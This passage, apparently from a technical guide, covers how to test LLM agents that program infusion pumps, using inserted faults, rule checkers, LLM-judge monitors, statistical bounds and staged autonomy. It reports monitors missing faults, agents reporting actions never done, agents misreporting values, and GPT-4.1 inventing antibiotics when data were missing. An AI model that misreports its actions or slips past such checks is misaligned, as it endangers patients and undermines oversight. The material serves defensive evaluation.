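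Showing the judge the record system's responses helped most with misreported values, raising paired discrimination by 0.64. Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered it by 0.18. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered much less than the evidence it was given. These results suggest that a judge reviewing pump traces should see the pump's responses but not the agent's explanations.

The next table compares three kinds of check. The grader is MedAgentBench's own program, which uses the reference answers and so couldn't run on a real ward. The rule checker tests patient identity, required laboratory checks and doses, and whether the agent's reports match the record. In the last column, a fault counts as detected if most of the six judges flagged it after reading the full trace.

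| Inserted fault | Number | Nearest failure on the pump | Grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | near-miss parameter (identity) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | parameter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | near-miss parameter | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Valid code for the wrong drug, test or referral | 60 | near-miss parameter | 100% | 0% | 100% |
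| Order that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | wrong operation, or omission | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | wrong order (omission) | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Action reported but never done | 60 | omission and false report | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Misreported value | 60 | false report | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All faults | 416 | | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 traces with a skipped laboratory check because it doesn't test whether the agent looked at the result before placing the order. The rule checker found a similar fault in nine of the 587 unmodified runs that the grader accepted. In those nine, the agent correctly placed no order but had never fetched the result that justified this decision.

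By contrast, the rule checker caught every skipped check but no wrong codes. None of the rules Ghafouri describes compares a code with the one the task called for. The pump's exact-match rule for drug codes would catch wrong codes without a judge.

The judges did worst on misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which a judge had called a faulty trace safe, and in nine of them the judge had pointed out that the reported value contradicted the record. A team that uses a judge should therefore explicitly tell it to reject any trace with such a contradiction.

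A combined check that flags a trace when either the rule checker or most of the judges flag it detected 97% of the faults. For every fault type except misreported values, at least one of the two methods alone caught every fault, so the combined check must have missed only misreported values, about 12 of the 60. It also produces the false alarms of both methods.

The individual judges differed mainly in how readily they flagged a trace. The largest, gpt-oss 120B, detected the most faults (96%) but also flagged 14% of correct traces. Gemma 3 27B detected 85% of faults and flagged 3% of correct traces, which gave it better paired discrimination (0.81, compared with 0.77 for gpt-oss 120B). MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma trained on medical data, scored 0.73. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any. Combining all six judges raised paired discrimination only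 to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same faults.

### How far these results apply to a device

The server in this study acknowledged each order without carrying it out, so no dose reached a patient and no device changed state. Although health records and pumps both involve orders, doses and patient identifiers, the study therefore has nothing comparable to a pump's air alarm or a rate left in its memory.

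The dose errors were also easy to detect. Every one was tenfold, and the pump's drug library would catch many overdoses of that size without access to the order. A judge that flags 80 micrograms per minute when the order is for 8 may well accept 9. Most of the correct traces into which these faults were inserted came from scripts too, and agents produced only two of the 34 that had a medication order.

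No fault in the set swaps two steps. A judge can find a skipped laboratory check by looking for a missing call, but to find an early `start` it has to notice that the right calls are all there in the wrong order. Sanayei and colleagues come closer to testing this. In 49 of their 637 pairs of faulty and correct traces, from a personal-assistant agent, they moved a call to after the agent's final reply. Their system, Sauron, looks up small parts of the trace and checks every claim against its source. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than Ghafouri's judges, it detected 97% of all faults with 2% false alarms. But its paired discrimination on the moved calls was only 0.69, the lowest of its 13 fault types.

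A simpler judge that used the same model and read the whole trace at once scored 1.00 on the moved calls. It scored −0.94 where the agent's report contradicted the final state, so it nearly always flagged the correct trace and accepted the faulty one. Using a strong model evidently does not guarantee that a judge will detect any particular type of fault. The moved calls are also an easy test of order, because a call after the final reply is easier to notice than two neighbouring calls in the wrong sequence.

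Each faulty trace in these studies also contains a single deliberate error, while an agent's own errors may be less clear-cut. Mohammadi had a model handle 60 customer-support cases and found that it stopped too early in 13. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted. In most of the cases the judge missed, the agent ended with a reply that sounded like a proper resolution, but none of the inserted faults ended that way. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but a team should expect its checks to do worse on real errors than on inserted ones.

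### What a single score hides

Suppose that an agent chooses a wrong operation in 3% of tasks, makes the calls in a wrong order in 1% and gives a near-miss parameter in 6%. These rates are invented, and no task has more than one fault. The checks detect 99% of the wrong operations, 95% of the wrong orders and 60% of the near-miss parameters. In 10,000 tasks, this gives:

| Failure | Faulty tasks | Detected | Missed |
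|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operation | 300 | 297 | 3 |
| Wrong order | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Near-miss parameter | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 752 | 248 |

Near-miss parameters make up 97% of the faults that the checks miss, but the pooled detection rate of about 75% doesn't show this. A team that saw only the pooled rate might spend a month perfecting the list of permitted operations and prevent three faulty calls. Raising detection of near-miss parameters from 60% to 70% would prevent 60 faulty calls.

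The pooled rate also depends on which faults the team inserts. The same checks would score 85% with equal numbers of each type, and 95% with eight wrong operations for every one wrong order and one near-miss parameter. In Ghafouri's study, the rule checker scored 71%, but it would have scored 83% if the wrong codes had been left out and 62% if there had been twice as many of them.

With separate rates, readers can also weigh the failures by harm. Three missed boluses of 480 micrograms may matter more than many infusion rates set 10% too high.

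### False alarms when faults are rare

A large share of the traces in a fault-insertion test are faulty, but most traces in actual use are correct, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false warnings. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of traces were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be true.

The figures for Gemma 3 27B reproduce this result. It detected 85% of the faults and flagged about 2.6% of correct traces, which Ghafouri rounds to 3%. For 10,000 traces:

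| | 1% faulty | 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces | 100 | 500 |
| True warnings (85% of faulty traces) | 85 | 425 |
| Correct traces | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| False warnings (2.6% of correct traces) | 257 | 247 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 25% | 63% |

If 1% of calls were faulty, a nurse would get about three false warnings for every true one. Lowering the judge's false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false warnings to about 10, and 90% of all warnings would then be true. It probably makes sense to let rules with almost no false alarms block calls, and to use a judge like this one to select traces for review after the task.

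Showing that a false alarm rate is low takes many correct traces. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct traces, but its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, if 5% of traces were faulty, only 55% of its warnings would be true. By the same confidence interval calculation, a team needs about 370 correct traces without an alarm to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,700 to show that it is below 0.1%.

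### Testing whether the tests are good enough

A set of inserted faults can itself be incomplete. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened the test cases for 222 agent tasks by removing or weakening one check at a time in the programs that judged them, for a total of 1,410 variations. They required each change to alter the verdict on at least one test case, because otherwise the test cases wouldn't reveal that the check was broken.

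The pump requires a `set_rate` after the *latest* `select_drug` before `start`. If a developer forgets the word "latest", rearranging the five calls of the correct trace would never expose the mistake, because each call appears only once. The test set needs a trace in which the agent selects a drug, sets the rate, selects a different drug and then calls `start`.

Yin and colleagues also tried three dummy programs: one that accepted everything, one that rejected everything, and one that accepted only the reference solution. A good test set has to expose all three. The third would pass any test containing only faulty traces and exact copies of the reference, so the pump's test set needs correct traces that differ from one another.

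In the main experiment, nineteen language models each wrote a program for every task to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. Among the nine models analysed in detail, at least 88% of these false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they were given. In one banking task, the program's list of allowed tools omitted a harmless query, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. The program had never accepted a complete correct solution while the model was writing it.

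If a language model writes checks for the pump, the team should confirm that each one accepts a correct trace before inserting any faults. If a check doesn't run, the team must count it as failed. Yin and colleagues had to discard 35 tasks from an existing benchmark because its software counted skipped tests as passed.

The most informative numerical faults lie just inside and just outside the tolerance. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, tested programs that compare the output of scientific software with a reference. They shifted numbers by between 0.5 and 10 times the tolerance. The programs accepted every shift up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every shift of 1.01 times or more.

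Such a test confirms that a program applies its tolerance correctly, but it can't reveal that the tolerance itself is wrong. After fixing the programs, Li and colleagues audited them on 1,200 new cases, 800 of them faulty. The programs accepted three faulty outputs. Two were electronic circuit values that differed from the reference by one unit, which was within a tolerance too wide for them.

### A set of faults for the pump

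The following set fills the main gaps for the pump. Each fault goes into a separate copy of a correct trace.

| Failure | Faults to insert | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operation | `give_bolus` in place of `set_rate`; an ordered bolus repeated after a lost response; `start` during an air alarm | `set_rate` with 6.0 repeated |
| Wrong order | neighbouring calls swapped; a different drug selected after `set_rate`, followed by `start` | `scan_patient` before `read_order` |
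| Omission | each required call removed in turn | a repeated `set_rate` removed |
| Near-miss rate | deviations of 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%, above and below the right rate; the dose copied as a rate | 6.00 in place of 6.0 |
| Near-miss identity or code | the next bed's pump; another patient's order; the code for another concentration | none, because only an exact match is acceptable |
| Changed circumstances | the doctor lowers the dose after `read_order`; air enters the line just before `start` | the agent rereads an unchanged order |

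The correct trace has four pairs of neighbouring calls that can be swapped. Swapping `read_order` and `scan_patient` is harmless, but each of the other three swaps breaks a rule. A rule-based monitor runs in milliseconds, so the team can test it on all 120 possible orders of the five calls and confirm that it accepts only the two correct ones. An LLM judge is slower and more expensive, so a team might test it only on swaps of neighbouring calls, using many different traces.

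The graded deviations show where a check stops noticing that a rate is wrong. With the order for 8 micrograms per minute and a 5% tolerance, the right decisions are:

| Deviation | Rate above (mL/h) | Rate below (mL/h) | Dose (micrograms per minute) | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.12 | 5.88 | 8.16 or 7.84 | accept |
| 5% | 6.3 | 5.7 | 8.4 or 7.6 | accept, exactly at the limit |
| 10% | 6.6 | 5.4 | 8.8 or 7.2 | reject |
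| 50% | 9.0 | 3.0 | 12 or 4 | reject |

If the pump accepts only steps of 0.1 mL/h, the team can use 6.1 and 5.9 for the 2% deviation. The 5% deviation tests a value exactly on the limit, which a program may reject because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. A rule that compares the rate with the order should get every row right. A judge may get worse as the deviation shrinks, so the team should report its detection rate for each size. With only an overall rate, a judge that catches every 50% error but no 10% errors would score the same as one that catches half of each.

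The team should also vary the doses and concentrations in the orders, and include some orders for which 9.0 mL/h is correct. If every test used an order for 8 micrograms per minute, a program that always accepted rates from 5.7 to 6.3 mL/h would pass without reading the order.

The team should run the faults through each check separately before it tests the whole gateway. If the precedence monitor is broken, the firmware may still refuse an early `start`, which would hide the defect in a test of the whole gateway. Some traces should also contain two faults that are consistent with each other, such as another patient's order and a rate that matches it, because a check that compares the agent's values only with each other would miss them.

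Sixty faults of each type would be a reasonable start. If a check catches all 60, its true miss rate on such faults is probably below 6%. Faulty copies of the same trace aren't independent, so the 60 faults should come from close to 60 different traces. Those traces should also come from the agent that will run the pump, because scripted traces may not reveal false alarms. Mohammadi added a rule about the required sequence of calls that caught all 50 faults of one type and raised no alarm on scripted traces. The rule then flagged 27 of 47 traces by a real agent that the other rules had accepted, although some of those 27 may have contained genuine errors.

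Finally, the team should hold back some faults until it has finished adjusting the checks, as Li and colleagues did with their 1,200 cases. It should also add to the set every real error the agent makes, in the simulator or in use, and rerun the whole set whenever the model, tools or rules change.

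## Measuring the agent's error rates and deciding whether it may act

Inserted faults measure how well the checks work, but not how often the agent makes mistakes. To measure that, a team has to run the agent on many tasks and count its errors, including the bad calls that the gateway blocked. Otherwise, a gateway that blocks nine in ten bad calls will make the agent seem much more reliable than it is.

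### Scoring operation, order and value separately

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) gives tool calls four separate scores, for whether the task needed a tool, whether the model chose the right tools, whether it called them in the right order, and whether the parameters were correct. One language model wrote test scenarios and the expected calls for seven sets of software tools, and another model scored them.

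| Score | Fully correct | Partly correct | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Right tools | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Right order (181 cases with several calls) | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| Right parameters | 42% | 57% | 1% |

These figures describe how well a model writes test cases, so they can't be used to predict an agent's error rates. They do show that a high average can include some low scores. The mean of the four scores was 0.911, but the mean of each case's worst score was 0.781. Tools for the messaging service Slack averaged 0.886 overall but only 0.576 for order.

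If a team scored the pump agent this way, a trace with an early `start` would get full marks for recognizing that tools were needed, choosing them and setting their parameters, but zero for order. It would average 0.75, although the patient received more than three times the ordered dose. If the other 99 traces in the test were perfect, the overall score would be 0.9975.

Partial credit has the same effect. In *From Scanning Guidelines to Action*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate an ultrasound robot, with a reward of up to 1 for each call. Their formula gives 0.55 to a call with the right tool and all the right fields but a wrong value in every field. Partial credit is sensible in training because it gives the model something to improve on. If the same formula were used as a safety score, a `set_rate` call with the wrong value of 9.0 mL/h would get more than half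 the maximum score.

A safety test should therefore pass or fail each trace separately on operation, order and value. The team should report the number of failures of each kind next to the number of traces in which that failure could have occurred. They should also report separately any kind of error that could kill a patient, such as giving a bolus that was never prescribed.

### Rates that leave out earlier failures

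Scoring in stages is another way to separate errors. In *RGFC*, Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) check whether the tool's name is on the list the model received, then whether the fields match the tool's schema, and then whether the user's request supports each value, stopping at the first failure.

The name check only establishes that the tool exists. `give_bolus` would pass even when it was the wrong operation, so a team can't treat the result as a rate of wrong operations. The value check, like simple source tracing, would reject a correctly calculated rate.

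Any staged score also has a changing denominator. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pump tasks:

| Question | Tasks that reached it | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right operations? | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Right order? | 960 | 12 | 1.3% |
| Right values? | 948 | 60 | 6.3% |

The 6.3% rate of wrong values covers only the 948 tasks that had no earlier fault. Nobody scored the values in the other 52, so the share of all tasks with a wrong value could be anywhere from 6.0% to 11.2%. In an extreme case, an agent could choose the wrong operation in 900 of 1,000 tasks, get the values right in the remaining 100, and score 100% for values. To avoid this, the team can label each failure by its first faulty call but still score every value the agent gave.

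Garimella and colleagues also let models retry after a failure, up to 15 attempts in total, telling them only that the call was wrong. The average share of calls that passed all the stages rose from 43.8% to 58.6%, but agreement with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.511 to 0.540. Retrying helped the models pass the checks but did little to improve their performance on the task. A team that lets its agent retry should therefore count first attempts separately.

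### What studies of machines and hospitals have counted

Hofmann and colleagues published one of the few error counts for an agent that changes settings on a physical controller. They gave each of five models 50 typed commands for changing four settings on an industrial controller. Of the 250 commands, 15 failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano failed on two commands each, and GPT-5 mini failed on one. Two open-weight models, with 20 and 32 billion parameters, failed on five each. The paper lists 16 errors because one command went wrong in two ways.

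| Error | Number | Equivalent on the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign in a relative change | 9 | near-miss parameter |
| The same call made twice | 3 | wrong operation (repeat) |
| A misread verb, such as "drop" taken to mean "set" | 2 | wrong operation |
| The tool for relative changes used to set a value | 1 | wrong operation |
| A request for confirmation instead of an action | 1 | none |

Hofmann and colleagues attribute most of the nine sign errors to a missing minus sign. The test counted the request for confirmation as a failure, but on a pump, asking for confirmation might be the best response to an unclear command. The absence of ordering errors doesn't show that the agent got the order right, because the test compared only the final settings.

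*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, where GPT-4.1 looked up patient records using five tools. The model did six tasks for eight patients, ten times each, and never chose the wrong tool. Its errors were in setting the parameters and reading the results. For example, it sometimes requested laboratory results over so many days that the answer exceeded the record limit, or over so few that the latest result was missing. When the antibiotic data were unavailable, it once reported two antibiotics copied from the example in its instructions.

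The same model did far worse in a factory setting. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, asked six models questions about batches of welds, such as which of eight welds showed the most tool wear. GPT-4.1 answered 7 of 18 questions correctly, GPT-4.1 mini 12, and the reasoning model o4-mini 17. Three Claude models each answered all 18 correctly.

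Ajenifujah and colleagues then examined the traces of 72 attempts, 15 of which had failed. They attribute ten failures to incomplete coverage, four to combining the values wrongly and one to an invalid call. These categories don't capture an ordering error that nine of the 15 shared. The agent had to load a weld before reading its data, and the tools kept only the last weld loaded. In those nine attempts, the agent loaded all eight welds before reading anything, so the readings that followed came from the last one. It then gave the first weld on the list as its answer.

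This is a wrong order in the three-way split because every call belonged to the task, but each reading had to come before the next weld was loaded. When the researchers turned off the setting that lets the model make several calls in one turn, GPT-4.1 went from 25 correct answers out of 60 to all 60. A pump gateway would have the same weakness if one tool selected a pump and `set_rate` acted on the last pump selected.

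Bi and colleagues report only combined scores. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on ten ultrasound guidelines and tested it on ten others, without a robot. The share of steps with both the right tool and the right parameters rose from 65.1% to 89.7%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 53.8% to 92.3%. A step counted as correct if it matched the reference answer written by a larger model. The completion rates match 7 and 12 tasks out of 13, which suggests a small test. With a real robot and three volunteers, all the spine and kidney scans succeeded and one gallbladder scan failed.

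Across these studies, wrong values are common and pure ordering errors look rare. But only the weld study used tasks in which a wrong order could easily change the result, and wrong order was the most frequent pattern among its failures.

### Small models in the device and large ones outside it

Bi and colleagues chose a small model because a robot needs quick answers from affordable hardware. A pump has even less room for a large model, and a hosted model needs a network connection.

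Very small models can choose tools well after training. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, trained a model with 270 million parameters to operate a phone. On 965 test requests it always named the right functions, but all the parameters matched in only 76.5%. The phone's software could recover from every remaining error, mostly optional settings that the model left out and the software set to "false". A pump shouldn't fill in missing parameters this way, because a default concentration could be wrong by a factor of two. Each request also took about 13 seconds on the phone.

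Untrained small models are much less reliable. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) tested five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The prompts named the tool and gave every value, so the models only had to copy them into JSON. The best result was 79%, using a program that extracted the JSON from the surrounding text. Only 5 of 1,000 outputs were valid JSON as written. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a word game with an on-device model, reports similar problems, including translated field names, truncated outputs, and valid JSON with wrong values. A schema check would catch all of these except the wrong values.

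Mid-sized models can perform as well as hosted ones. In the home-automation study, Kasnesis and colleagues found that Gemma4 26B got 90.7% of cases right across five jobs, compared with 89.6% for the hosted Claude Haiku 4.5. The hosted models were clearly better only at writing code. No model was best at all five jobs, and larger models didn't always beat smaller ones.

A model of that size won't fit in a pump, but a hospital could run it on its own server. The pump would then contain only the interlocks and the final checks, which need very little computing power.

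### Whether stronger models will solve the problem

Some builders expect these errors to disappear as models improve, and good evidence supports part of this. Nearly all the device studies tested models well behind the current frontier. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, and the newer models in the weld study answered every question in the main test. A 6% failure rate from 2025 is probably far too high an estimate for today's best models.

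The improvement isn't uniform, though. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5 nano on the industrial controller. When Ajenifujah and colleagues reworded three of their weld questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 72 of 81 attempts right and the smaller Haiku 4.5 got 80. Opus made all nine of its errors on one question, in which several welds were practically tied and the model had to apply a tie-break rule.

Some errors also start outside the model, such as when a doctor types 80 instead of 8 or somebody changes the order after the agent has read it. A stronger model can't detect these errors. The increase from 25 to 60 correct answers came from changing one setting while keeping the same model. Builders who need a model that works without a network can't use the strongest ones.

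Stronger models will probably make all three failures much rarer, but measurement will still be necessary, because rare failures are harder to detect in testing and one error in 10,000 infusions still matters if the drug can kill.

### From errors per call to errors per task

An agent's error rate per call looks better than its error rate per task. If each call is correct with probability p and the errors are independent, all five calls in the pump's task are correct with probability p⁵.

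| Errors per call | Five-call tasks with at least one error | Faulty tasks in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50% | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 |

Real errors may not follow this formula. With 89.7% of steps correct, the ultrasound agent should complete about 58% of five-step tasks, but it completed 92.3% of its tasks. Either some wrong steps didn't prevent the task from being completed, or the errors were concentrated in a few tasks. A team should therefore measure the error rate per task directly and use the formula only for rough planning.

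### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the agent completes n tasks without a single near-miss parameter. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. After 100 clean runs the rate could still be 3%, and after 300 it could be 1%. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 clean runs. (A two-sided 95% interval is a little stricter and needs about 3,700, the same number as for false alarms.)

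If some runs fail, the team needs more of them:

| Failures observed | Runs needed to claim fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The team has to set the number of runs in advance. If it keeps adding runs until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. It should also expect a good agent to fail sometimes. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs.

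The team needs 3,000 runs for each of the three failures, though one run can count toward all three if each failure could occur in it. Testing whether the agent repeats a bolus after a lost response, for example, takes 3,000 runs in which a bolus is ordered and the response is lost. For 95% confidence in all three claims together, the team needs about 4,100 clean runs for each failure.

This many runs is affordable in a simulator. The weld tasks cost between $0.02 and $0.32 each, depending on the model, so 3,000 runs would cost $60 to $960. It is harder to write enough different cases and make the simulated pump realistic.

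For much rarer failures, the team can combine two measurements. If the agent requests a wrong rate in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the rate check misses fewer than 1 in 20 such errors, a wrong rate should reach the pump in fewer than 1 in 20,000 tasks. Showing that directly would take 60,000 clean runs. The combined estimate holds only if the check catches the agent's own errors as reliably as the errors inserted to test it.

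### When runs are not independent

The formula assumes that each run is a fresh draw from the tasks the agent will meet in use. Repeating the same case breaks this assumption, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. In the Tokyo study, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer in all ten runs for some patients when it had to count the days of treatment after an infection had cleared. In the audit of the weld study, it gave the same wrong answer to one question in all three attempts. On the industrial controller, four of the five models failed command 48.

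Repeated runs of the same case can provide much less evidence than the same number of different cases. GPT-4.1 reported the body weight of all eight patients correctly in all ten runs. The upper bound on its error rate would be about 4% if those 80 answers were independent, but 31% if the ten runs for each patient were effectively copies, leaving only eight results. A team that wants 3,000 runs should therefore write 3,000 different cases, or as many as it can, varying the drug, dose, concentration, wording and state of the pump.

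Different test cases can fail for the same reason. If the agent misreads one unit of measurement, every order written in that unit fails. In one setting, Shahriar and Mastoi's most accurate model scored 100% on three of five tools and 0% on another, for an average of 75%. If the test set had left out the tool with the 0% score, the average would have been about 94%. The team should list the drugs, units of measurement and kinds of order used on the ward, and report the number of test runs for each.

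Finally, the bound applies only to tasks like the tested ones, and the tasks on the ward may differ. Nurses use abbreviations, interrupt each other and ask for two things at once.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the regulatory guidance that applies to an agent depends largely on whether it responds to the patient's measurements. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that automatically adjust a treatment using feedback from a sensor on the patient. Its examples include ventilators that adjust the oxygen level based on blood oxygen, and systems that adjust the rate of a blood pressure drug based on measured blood pressure.

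An agent that sets the pump to a fixed, ordered rate of 8 micrograms per minute doesn't fit this description. If it also reads the blood pressure monitor and changes the dose within the doctor's limits, it probably does. With that added permission, many more recommendations would apply, covering sensors, control algorithms, safety features and the user interface, as well as tests with simulated patients, with real hardware connected to a simulation, and with users.

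The guidance isn't binding. It lists hazards that automation can introduce, including flaws in the algorithm, a lack of transparency and automation bias (people's tendency to believe automated information without verifying it). It gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, so manufacturers should discuss their design and test plan with FDA through its Q-Submission process, which provides feedback before a formal application. A team building a pump agent should do this before it settles on sample sizes.

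Models change faster than devices do. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they could have. If FDA accepts the plan as part of the application, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change the plan describes. A hosted model that its provider may alter without notice would fit badly into such a plan, so a fixed version that the manufacturer controls would be much more suitable.

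In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale and document the results. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating agents, that this regulation is binding, while the EU's guidance on how it interacts with the AI Act is not. The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. As adopted in 2024, it applies the high-risk requirements to such devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone this by up to a year, so manufacturers should check which date is in force before planning around it.

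Little research covers the long-term monitoring that regulators expect. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 mainly concern how agents behave in tests, and only 14 concern whether the results stay valid over time. ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 still apply to the rest of the device.

### What to retest after a change

A clean result belongs to one combination of model, instructions, tools and settings. Small changes to that combination can have large effects, as these results show:

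- Shahriar and Mastoi changed only the way a model picks its next word, from always taking the likeliest to choosing partly at random. One model's success rate fell from 72% to 32%.
- Google had trained a version of the phone model on seven kinds of action. On the fifteen kinds that Rezagholizadeh and Samiee added, it scored 17.2%, compared with 29.3% for the version without that training.
- Garimella and colleagues tested six small models with tool lists of different lengths. On one set of tasks, the pass rate fell from 62.6% with short lists to 9.1% with long ones.

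Longer parameter lists also seem to make agents less reliable. Karumuri and colleagues found lower scores for tools with more parameters, and the number of tools mattered less. It is therefore worth testing the agent again after adding an optional field to `set_rate`.

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model, model version or compression | all the agent's runs, and the false alarm tests of every check |
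| Instructions or generation settings | the same |
| Tool list, descriptions or parameters | the same, plus the inserted faults and the review of the rules |
| Rules, tolerances or drug library | the inserted faults and the correct traces |
| Pump firmware | lost responses, alarms, reading back and interlocks |

Compression belongs in the table because developers often shrink a model to fit a device after testing the full version. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee measured accuracy on the uncompressed model but ran a compressed one on the phone. Hofmann and colleagues tested five models on a test controller, then used a different 8-billion-parameter model on a real spray-coating machine, so the failure rates from their test don't apply to that machine.

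Before repeating 3,000 runs, a team can test the old and new versions on the same few hundred cases. It should compare the individual results as well as the totals. When Shahriar and Mastoi changed the setting for their largest Qwen model, its score rose slightly, from 75 to 79 out of 100. But 15 prompts succeeded only with the old setting and 19 only with the new one, so a third of the results changed. On a pump, the new failures could include a bolus that the old version handled correctly.

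### From reading to acting alone

A team can extend the agent's authority in stages, up to letting it run the pump, requiring evidence before each stage.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the team needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | read the order and the pump's state, and answer questions | few false reports in tests, including tests with missing data |
| Proposing | also write calls, which the gateway checks and records but never sends | every check detects its inserted faults in the simulator |
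| Acting with approval | make calls that the gateway sends after a nurse approves them | few errors in proposals for real orders, and nurses who catch faulty calls in simulation |
| Acting alone | make certain calls without approval | an upper bound for each failure that meets a limit set in advance |

An agent that only reads data can still cause harm. A nurse who is told that a patient is on an antibiotic may act on it, and GPT-4.1 invented two antibiotics when the data were missing. The tests for this stage should remove data on purpose and count how often the agent responds that it can't answer.

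The proposing stage gives the team real orders in the words that staff use, which a simulator can't provide. The nurse programs the pump as usual without seeing the agent's proposal, and the software later compares the proposal with what the nurse entered. When they differ, a pharmacist who doesn't know which is which decides which was right, because the nurse will sometimes be wrong. A ward that starts 40 infusions a day would collect 3,000 comparisons in 75 days.

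Once the nurse approves the agent's calls, the team also has to measure how often she catches faulty ones. It can do this only in simulation, since nobody should deliberately send a faulty call to a patient's pump. The team should also keep counting the errors in the agent's requests, including the ones she rejects. If it counts only harmful infusions, the agent will look more reliable than it is, because the nurse stops some of its errors, and at the next stage she will no longer be there to stop them.

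The team should base the error limit for letting the agent act alone on how much harm is acceptable. Suppose clinicians accept at most one harmful infusion caused by the agent per 100,000 tasks, and the checks miss up to 5% of its harmful requests. The agent may then make a harmful request in at most 1 of 5,000 tasks. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 15,000 test runs without a harmful request. If the team can't complete that many, the agent should stay at the approval stage.

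Authority should also depend on the operation. The agent could call `read_order` without approval from the beginning, and perhaps later `set_rate` and `start` for a fixed order, because the software can calculate the right rate. `give_bolus` and `pause` should always require approval, however good the agent's record is. A clinician should continue to make any dose changes in response to blood pressure, at least until the team has met the recommendations for closed-loop devices.

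When the calls always run in the same order, the team should also ask whether the agent needs to make them. Ajenifujah and colleagues note that a short ordinary program could answer all of their weld questions, and such a program could also make the pump's five calls. The agent is useful for understanding what the nurse wants. It can pass that request to the `start_ordered_infusion` tool and leave the five calls to ordinary code.

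The team should write down the conditions for revoking the agent's authority before granting any. If even one harmful call passes every check, that operation should require approval again until the team has found the cause. After a change of model, operations should also require approval until the new version has completed its own runs.
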